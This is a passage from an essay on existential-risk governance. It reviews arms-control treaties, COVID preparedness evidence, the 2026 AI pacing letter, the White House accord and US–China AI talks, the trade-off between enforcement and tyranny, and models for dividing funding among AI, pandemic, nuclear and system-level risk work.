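The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has broader terms. It bans microbes and toxins for hostile use whatever their origin, so it covers pathogens that nobody had imagined when governments drafted it. But it provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for the treaty documents, was expanding a secret biological weapons programme at about the time it joined, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory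 in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Negotiators then spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does provide for inspectors, has done better. By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspection doesn't guarantee compliance, since Syria declared only part of its arsenal and kept using chemical weapons. It would also catch fewer violations in biology, where the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Still, the Soviet case shows that a ban does little when d, the chance of detection, is low and nobody has arranged a penalty.

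Nuclear arms control has a more mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the number. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 short- and medium-range missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

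The agreements have since ended. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China, which neither treaty covered, had at least 600 warheads by 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2020.

This history gives some support to Schmachtenberger's view that rivalry is the underlying problem. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending, and the treaties collapsed once hostility returned. Agreements that last only while the parties are on good terms give the least protection when it is most needed. But neither Russia nor the United States has rebuilt anything like its 1986 arsenal, so the treaties had some lasting effect.

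### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 was a better test of general preparation than a treaty against one weapon. In October 2019, just before the pandemic, a group of health-security organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, but by the middle of 2022 more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19.

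In 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a comparison of 177 countries in *The Lancet*. They found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust predicted infections better. If that association were causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the level in Denmark would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections. It is far from certain that the association is causal, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

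In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the index, reported that higher scores did go with fewer excess deaths after they corrected for under-reporting and for the age of each population. Rich countries have more old people and count their dead more carefully, which makes their results look worse in the raw figures. The United States still did much worse than its score predicted. The scores seem to measure real capacity in laboratories, plans and hospitals, but not whether a government will use it or whether the public will cooperate.

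The clearest successes, on ozone, declared chemical weapons and large asteroids, each concerned a single hazard, and people could count what they were trying to change. This is only weak evidence against general work, because a programme that made several disasters less likely would leave nothing to count. Still, no institution meant to lower many existential risks at once has a measured record of doing so, which should trouble anyone who wants to move money from specific to general work. The Kigali Amendment suggests a more modest form of general work, in which people build an institution for one problem and then extend it to the next.

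### The AI agreements of 2026

The coordination problem is now acute in AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed.

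The employees wanted the option to slow down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They didn't promise to slow down or ask anyone else to do so yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The vagueness probably made it easier for competitors to sign the same letter, but it also meant the letter contained no commitment specific enough to break.

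The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which revised its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, so one company can show restraint, but a pause of years would be much harder to sustain.

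On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord has four parts. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole system.

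*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and the accord's text suggests only that writing these steps into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company that breaks the accord faces little more than embarrassment, and each company influences the chance of detection by choosing who inspects it.

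On 3 December, officials met the companies and set deadlines for carrying out the accord, which The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make the accord more than symbolic, but they concern setting up the system, so meeting them won't show that it catches problems. The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

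Companies can also deliver less than they promise. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the access evaluators have received but thinks it falls short of the pledge, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This is one commentator's view, though the motive he describes is plausible.

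Competition law is another obstacle to a joint slowdown. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Courts normally have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to make less of something. If companies can't legally slow down together and would be ruined by slowing down alone, they need a government to impose the same rule on all of them.

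Congress could do that, but not easily. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin notes that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a strong AI law, overriding a veto would also take the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures are more likely to pass, such as protecting the weights of advanced models from theft and tightening controls on chip exports to China.

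### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described its purpose in a speech covered by Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, and that he expected them to share good methods for testing advanced models before release.

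Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. This oral understanding, which the two sides describe differently, is much weaker than New START, under which the US and Russia inspected each other's missile bases. Trump has also said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

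The incident channel may be the most valuable part, because it requires little trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's movements. But a hotline fails if one side won't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

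A treaty may matter less if the countries that are behind depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and sometimes steal secrets. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China too, though probably by less. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with domestic rules and widening them later. China's dependence on American work weakens the claim that nobody can slow down first, but the estimates are uncertain, and the argument fails if Chinese companies can replace what they now copy.

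Parts of this new system could also help reduce other risks. The two governments could use the incident channel to report a laboratory leak or a false missile warning at almost no extra cost. The accord's internal controls already cover biological and chemical threats, so they might help prevent an engineered pandemic. Most of the rest is specific to AI. Knowing how to test a language model doesn't prepare an auditor to inspect a vaccine factory, and tools that track large clusters of AI chips won't detect a pathogen.

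### Enforcement and tyranny

Stronger enforcement would fix many of these weaknesses, but at the extreme it would create a new existential risk, because a government able to stop every dangerous project on Earth could also prevent anyone from removing it from power.

Bostrom goes furthest in considering such enforcement, as a defence against a future invention as dangerous as his easily made bomb. He illustrates it with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while officials and AI systems watched for signs of danger. He adds that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did. Bostrom doesn't recommend building it today, and he acknowledges that "turnkey totalitarianism" is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it.

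Cremer and Kemp think that the proposal itself could help aspiring autocrats. They point out that the US Congress passed the Patriot Act only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the act underpins much of the surveillance Edward Snowden later exposed. Similarly, the threat of sudden nuclear war put the power to launch nuclear weapons in the hands of one person, the president. They also see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and they note that the organisations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as armed forces and giant technology companies, often run the surveillance.

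A study of natural disasters found that more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of each disaster. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a government may use emergency powers when a disaster is going badly in ways that a measure of severity doesn't capture.

The acceptable risk of tyranny depends on how much existential risk enforcement removes. If global surveillance halved an existential risk of one in six, it would still make the future worse if it brought more than a one in 11 chance of permanent tyranny. If the existential risk is 1 per cent, the superforecasters' median for extinction, the limit falls to about one in 200. People who accept high estimates of catastrophe can therefore justify far more dangerous remedies, which is a good reason to examine those estimates carefully before anyone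 acts on them.

Rivalry between states also offers some protection against lasting tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries abroad. Under a world government, there would be no such countries to compare with and no outside power that might intervene. Ending rivalry could therefore reduce the danger of war but make a tyranny more likely to last.

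Schmachtenberger accepts that catastrophe and dystopian control are both possible. He calls them "attractors", meaning conditions towards which civilisation tends to drift, and hopes for a "third attractor" that avoids both. People would coordinate without being forced, because they understood their situation better and had less to gain from harming one another. This aim is appealing, but it leaves unclear how to stop the few people who would destroy civilisation if they could. Better public understanding won't persuade all of them, and one person may be enough to cause the destruction.

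The democratic control that Cremer and Kemp want doesn't guarantee good decisions, since elected legislators passed the Patriot Act. On AI, though, the American public seems more cautious than its leaders. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

Some enforcement needs much less power over people because it targets scarce materials and equipment. Inspectors can monitor enriched uranium, DNA synthesis and large clusters of AI chips without monitoring people's homes. This works only if the dangerous technology requires something scarce. It would fail against Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, and would gradually stop working for AI if dangerous systems came to run on ordinary computers.

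## Dividing effort between AI, other risks and common causes

Inspecting DNA suppliers and chip clusters takes money and skilled people that could go to alignment research or vaccines instead. A risk is tractable if extra work lowers it a lot. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "principle of proportionality" for risks that are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. Under this principle, the world should divide its resources among the risks in proportion to each one's share of the total risk.

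Under Ord's estimates, AI would receive about $600 million of every $1 billion, engineered pandemics $200 million and nuclear war only $6 million. The amount for nuclear war depends heavily on which risks are counted as part of it. Ord attributes more than one percentage point of existential risk to war between great powers, and one percentage point would justify about $60 million.

### Where proportionality comes from

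Ord doesn't prove the principle. He credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who offers something similar in *Areas of endeavour*, but only as a conjecture. Cotton-Barratt suggests that if people know how valuable it would be to solve each of several problems, but not how hard each one is, they work on them all at once and divide resources in proportion to the benefit of solving each.

The principle does follow if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending has the same effect. Let x be the total spending on a risk of size r, and suppose that each doubling of x lowers the risk by k × r × ln 2, where k measures tractability. An extra dollar then lowers the risk by

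k × r / x

The best division makes this number equal for every risk. If it were higher for pandemics than for AI, moving a dollar from AI to pandemics would lower total risk. When k is the same for every risk, r/x must be too, so spending must be proportional to risk.

Ignorance is one reason to expect logarithmic returns. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers problems whose cost nobody can estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. Suppose a solution might cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If L is the lowest plausible cost and H the highest, the chance of having solved the problem after spending z is

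ln(z/L) / ln(H/L)

Going from $10 million to $20 million adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

A field made up of many separate problems also has roughly logarithmic returns, if the problems vary widely in difficulty and the hardest ones aren't also the most valuable. Cotton-Barratt tested this with 100 imaginary problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, with people working on all of them in parallel. As total effort rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the value of another unit fell to about a quarter of what it had been. With logarithmic returns it would have fallen to a fifth, so the approximation is decent.

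Proportionality depends heavily on this assumption. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tends to treat returns as logarithmic. But Open Philanthropy used a different model for GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health. In that model, the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/x^0.375, where x is the amount spent. The ideal spending on a risk of size r is then proportional to r^2.67, so a risk three times as large should get 19 times the money. If returns diminished faster, in proportion to 1/x², it should get only 1.7 times as much.

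Critics of Ord's chapter also object that he hardly tries to estimate tractability, even though k matters as much as r. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, while nobody knows what it would take to make superintelligent AI safe. Ord estimates that AI risk is three times as large as the risk from engineered pandemics. If work on pandemics were three times as tractable, the two should get equal funding.

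Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to think tractability usually varies less than one might guess. In his model, tractability (k) is roughly p / ln(H/z), where z is the spending so far and p is the chance that people will have solved the problem by the time spending reaches H. For the same p, a problem that might take 1,000 times the spending so far is still a third as tractable as one that might take ten times.

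The logarithm does not offset a low p, however. This matters most for attempts to change the generating process, because Civilization Emerging itself calls the necessary social change unprecedented. If that change has a 1 per cent chance of ever succeeding and another project has a 50 per cent chance, their tractability differs by a factor of fifty, which is more than any plausible difference in how much risk they address.

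### A break-even rule

Spending on each risk in proportion to its size gives no way to set the budget for a common cause such as rivalry. Rivalry contributes to the risks from AI, pandemics and war, which already make up the total, so it has no separate share. An easier approach is to compare how much a given amount of money would reduce the total risk if spent on a single risk or on a common cause.

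Let s be AI's share of total existential risk, and suppose that AI-focused work would cut AI risk by a fraction a. It then removes a × s of the total. Let c be the share of total risk that passes through the generating process, including the part of AI risk that does, and suppose that system-level work would cut it by a fraction g. System-level work is better when

g × c > a × s

For example, if AI makes up 60 per cent of the risk, 80 per cent of the risk passes through the generating process, and AI-focused work would cut AI risk by 1 per cent, then system-level work reduces total risk more only if it cuts the risk passing through that process by more than 0.75 per cent. The next table gives this threshold for other shares, with a still at 1 per cent.

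| AI's share of the risk | 80% passes through the process | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.38% | 0.75% | 1.5% |

The rule adds up reductions instead of multiplying chances of survival, which makes little difference when the risks are as small as Ord's.

Breadth adds little value if AI dominates the total risk. Since c can't exceed 100 per cent, breadth can multiply the value of system-level work by at most 1/s. If AI accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, that limit is 1.67. A reform that cut the risks it affected by half the percentage by which AI-focused work cuts AI risk would therefore reduce total risk by less, even if every risk passed through the generating process. If AI's share is 24 per cent, as in the superforecasters' estimates for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, the limit is about four.

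A realistic c is probably well below 100 per cent. If AI's share of the total risk is 60 per cent, and half of that comes from faults that a careful developer without rivals would also miss, then c is at most 70 per cent. Nobody has measured g for any reform, but nobody has measured a either, so the lack of data counts against both.

### Lasting effects, urgency and overlap

A reform that permanently lowered risk would have a much lower threshold to meet. In the constant-risk model, where r is the risk per century, cutting the risk by a small fraction in every century is worth about 1/r times as much as cutting it by the same fraction in this century alone. If r is one in six, as Ord estimates, the permanent cut is worth about six times as much, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.13 per cent.

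This advantage is easy to lose. If Muñoz Morán is right that effects rarely last more than fifty years, later centuries add nothing to a reform's value. They add little if risk is about to fall anyway, because a reform would have little risk left to reduce. If alignment methods also keep working for centuries, the value of alignment work grows too, and the threshold returns to 0.75 per cent.

Urgency mostly favours work on AI. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, people should give preference to risks that might come early. Nobody knows when each risk will arrive, but more people will probably join the effort later, and they will be too late to help with any that come early. Because extra work has diminishing returns, work done now adds more when those people don't have time to contribute.

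Suppose that all the AI risk comes in the next 20 years and that a reform takes 30 years to have any effect. The reform can then affect only the 40 per cent of risk that doesn't come from AI. If four-fifths of that passes through the generating process, c falls from 80 to 32 per cent, and the threshold rises to 1.9 per cent.

But slow institutional change is also a reason to start now. Ord thinks early action has more leverage but is easier to waste, because people can't yet see the danger clearly. He therefore suggests early work should often build knowledge and capacity instead of attacking the problem directly.

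Some projects count as work on both AI risk and common causes. If an agreement between the United States and China cut AI risk by 1 per cent and all other risks by 0.5 per cent, it would remove 0.8 per cent of the total. That is more than an AI project would achieve by removing 0.6 per cent, and more than any purely system-level project would achieve if it affected 80 per cent of the risk and reduced that share by less than 1 per cent. The incident channel between the two governments is a small example of a project that does both.

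Safe AI might also lower the other risks, but this adds less to the value of AI-focused work than it seems to. On Ord's figures, there is a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe anyway. In that case, if AI turns out to be good at stopping pandemics, people will benefit whether or not anyone funds another alignment project. The project adds this benefit only if it prevents an AI catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

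If people halved AI risk, its share of total existential risk would also fall, from 60 per cent to 43 per cent, and further AI work would have to achieve more to remain a better use of effort than work on other risks or common causes.

### When preventing everything costs too much

Proportionality divides a budget but doesn't set its size. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask how much consumption a society should give up to prevent disasters. They find that it can be a mistake to prevent every disaster that would be worth preventing on its own.

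In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a later date unless people prevent them, and each would cut consumption by half. Consumption is otherwise 1, both now and later. Welfare is

−(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later)

so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. People pay for prevention with a fraction of their consumption in both periods.

If only one catastrophe threatened, welfare without prevention would be −(1 + 2) = −3. Paying a fraction w of consumption to prevent it would give −2/(1 − w), which is also −3 when w is a third. So people would pay up to 33 per cent of their consumption.

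When both catastrophes threaten, later consumption is only a quarter and welfare is −5. Preventing one of them gives welfare of −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40 per cent. Background catastrophes therefore raise the amount worth paying from 33 to 40 per cent, because people who expect to be poor benefit more from any consumption they can protect. This holds only if welfare falls steeply enough as people get poorer, which Martin and Pindyck think it does.

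Preventing both catastrophes, however, is worth 60 per cent of consumption rather than 80, because people who have already given up 40 per cent find it much harder to give up more. The results below assume that each catastrophe costs 35 per cent to prevent.

| Catastrophes prevented | Most that people would pay | Welfare after paying 35% for each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | n/a | −5 |
| One | 40% | −4.62 |
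| Both | 60% | −4.73 |

The best plan is to prevent exactly one of the two catastrophes, even though each is worth preventing on its own. Someone who has already paid to prevent one would give up at most 33 per cent of their remaining resources to prevent the other, which is less than preventing it would cost.

Dealing with the worst danger first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, preventing the worst catastrophe is worth 50 per cent of consumption and costs 33 per cent. Preventing each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5 per cent and costs 20 per cent. If people could prevent only one, they should choose the worst. But if they can prevent more than one, the best plan is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the worst.

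Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven real dangers, including a mega-virus, a climate catastrophe and nuclear terrorism, but not AI. Preventing each one is worth more than it costs. Yet the best plan leaves out earthquakes and climate if society is moderately averse to risk, and earthquakes, storms and bioterrorism if it is very averse. They call the numbers speculative, and the fact that the best plan changes this much with risk aversion is a good reason not to rely on it.

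This is a weak argument against paying for both AI safety and vaccines today. Each of the seven programmes would permanently cost between 1 and 4 per cent of all consumption, whereas philanthropic spending on AI safety is less than 0.002 per cent of world output, too little to make other precautions unaffordable. The effect could matter for a decades-long worldwide halt to AI development, or for the remaking of the economy that Schmachtenberger wants.

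Their framework does contain a strong argument for system-level work: when one policy prevents several catastrophes, society pays for it only once. In the two-catastrophe example, a single programme that stopped both for 35 per cent would bring welfare to −3.08, far better than any plan in the table. This helps only if such a programme exists at that price.

### Why extinction reverses the result

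The background effect depends on people surviving. Suppose each of the two catastrophes would certainly kill everyone, instead of halving consumption. If only one were coming, people would pay a great deal to prevent it. If both were coming, preventing only one would be worth nothing, because everyone would still die. Preventing both would be worth as much as preventing a single catastrophe when it was the only one coming.

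So a background catastrophe that leaves people poorer raises the value of preventing another from 33 to 40 per cent of consumption, while one that kills everyone lowers it to zero. Preventing both is worth less than the sum of the separate values in the first case and more in the second. If extinction is likely but not certain, the value of preventing the other catastrophe falls but stays above zero, as in the earlier example of AI and one other risk.

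Deaths on a smaller scale don't cause the reversal. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) consider pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They estimate that society should be willing to give up more than 10 per cent of its consumption to prevent future pandemics, and the background risk of economic disasters accounts for a good part of that figure.

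They also mention the "dead anyway" effect, which works against the reversal. People who will probably die soon have less reason to save their money, so they lose less by giving it up. If people could pay for prevention entirely out of income they would receive after surviving, a background risk of extinction would lower the expected cost and benefit in the same proportion. But people have to pay for most prevention before the danger comes, so the reversal largely holds.

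### The world's budget and one person's

All these rules describe how the world as a whole should divide its effort, not how each donor should divide theirs. Ord advises individuals and groups to help bring the world's portfolio closer to the ideal one, which usually means putting all their effort into whatever is furthest below its ideal share.

Suppose the world spends $1.8 billion a year on AI risk and $300 million (an invented figure) on engineered pandemics, and that Ord's ratio of three to one is right. Spending on pandemics should then be $600 million, and with logarithmic returns an extra dollar there does twice as much good as one spent on AI risk. A donor with $50 million should give all of it to work on pandemics. A donor who instead split the money three to one would send $37.5 million to AI risk, which already gets more than its share.

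Skills can outweigh such a gap. A machine-learning researcher who would be three times as productive in AI as in biology should still choose AI, even if each unit of biology work is worth twice as much. Specialising is compatible with a balanced portfolio as long as other people cover the remaining risks. A virologist who thinks AI is the bigger danger doesn't have to retrain, and an alignment researcher doesn't have to work on asteroid risk as well.

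The danger is that everyone assumes somebody else is covering the other risks. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that other funders won't react to one's choices, but he notes that they may give more or less in response. A grant may persuade them that a field is worthwhile, or they may leave because the best projects already have money. A donor who moves $50 million to pandemics achieves much less if another donor responds by moving $40 million out.

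Organisations that supply most of a field's money can't treat the rest of the world's spending as fixed and put all their money into one area, because their own budgets are big enough to use up the best opportunities. They have to decide more as if they were dividing the whole world's budget, so Elga and colleagues' finding that people spread a whole budget too evenly is more relevant to them than to a small donor.

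### Who pays for what

Money for AI safety is growing very quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated in November, lists the main grantmakers. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money may appear in more than one row. These are the five largest funders in the bulletin by expected spending.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
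| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF (Survival and Flourishing Fund) | $35 million | $30 million |

The nine funders with figures for both years gave about $540 million in 2025 and expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, which gave around $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to a footnote in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Coefficient Giving now expects to spend as much on AI safety alone.

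If the work is no easier than before, the growth in funding makes each extra dollar less valuable. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a field with many funders, a dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the annual spending at the time. If R has permanently more than tripled, an extra dollar achieves about 30 per cent of what it did before. In the break-even example, *a* would fall from 1 to 0.3 per cent, and system-level work would have to cut its target by only 0.23 per cent to do better.

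However, the model treats money as the only resource. Cotton-Barratt points out that a field also needs people willing to work on the problem, and grants can triple much faster than the number of good researchers. When that happens, an extra dollar does less good, but an extra researcher may do more. A young scientist could therefore be right to work on AI even if the same figures give a donor good reason to fund something else.

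Nobody seems to keep an equally current list for biosecurity, nuclear risk or system-level work, but one fund's grants give some idea of the balance. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the fund gave about $34 million, or 86 per cent of its money, to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. Many organisations work in more than one area, so these figures are midpoints between a cautious and a generous count.

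That is a ratio of about 12 to 1. On Ord's estimates the ratio should be 3 to 1, and the tournament experts' median forecasts give about the same. The superforecasters thought a pathogen was very unlikely to kill everyone, so their medians give more than 30 to 1. The fund therefore puts either far too much into AI or too little, depending on whose forecasts are right. It may also have been right to lean towards AI if other funders were neglecting it.

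Besides philanthropists, AI companies fund their own safety research, and governments spend billions of dollars a year on preparing for epidemics and securing nuclear material. Whether such spending lowers existential risk is debatable, since a hospital that is ready for influenza may be no help against an engineered pathogen. But leaving it out of a comparison would make biosecurity look more neglected than it is.

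Governments spend heavily on nuclear weapons, while independent nuclear peace work has lost a major funder. A fairly small donor could probably make a visible difference to that work.

System-level work is the hardest to count because it is unclear what to include. A forecasting institute clearly belongs, but a newspaper, a court or a campaign against corruption might too. Schmachtenberger is right to call the field neglected if it is defined narrowly, because it is then tiny. Under a broad definition, it already receives a large part of government spending, so an extra million dollars would make little difference.

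### What would justify each priority

AI should come first if most of its risk arrives within the next ten or twenty years and much of it comes from technical faults that cooperation wouldn't fix. Both conditions would keep c low, because slow reforms would come too late and even fast ones would leave the technical faults in place. AI is also the largest named risk in every set of extinction forecasts, which limits how much anyone can gain by working more broadly. The best evidence against this priority would be a shortage of good AI projects. If grantmakers with three times the money fund work they would have rejected in 2025, the next dollar should probably go elsewhere.

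Unlike alignment research or efforts to end rivalry, work on pandemics has an estimate of how much particular measures would help. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that safeguards on AI models plus compulsory DNA screening would undo most of the increase in epidemic risk that they expected from AI. These are opinions, though, and they concern epidemics far short of extinction. The case for prioritizing pandemics would be even stronger if AI progressed slowly, since AI would then make up less of the risk, or if there were evidence that a pathogen could kill nearly everyone.

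There is also a good case for putting effort into reducing great-power rivalry, if war is as important a risk factor as Ord thinks. This is a more specific goal than changing the process that generates the risks, and diplomats already have familiar tools for it, such as treaties and hotlines.

Work on common causes deserves priority if existential risk will stay high for centuries without it and a reform made now would last. The potential gain is then so large that even a small chance of success could justify that priority. This option most needs a specific reform with a price and a believable estimate of g.

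Seeking such an estimate may be worth more than choosing between AI and common causes now. Suppose a reform has a 10 per cent chance of cutting the risk it targets by 5 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing. Its expected effect is a cut of 0.5 per cent, below the threshold of 0.75 per cent, so the money should go to AI, where it removes 0.6 per cent of total risk. But if a trial could reveal in advance whether the reform works, a funder could back it only when it does. The money would then remove 4 per cent of total risk one time in ten and 0.6 per cent the rest of the time, for an average of 0.94 per cent. If results are proportional to spending, the trial would be worth up to a third of the budget.

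Governments could test some measures against the common causes of existential risks, although nobody can run a trial on a whole civilisation. For example, one country could require independent risk estimates for dangerous research and see whether laboratories there change their plans.
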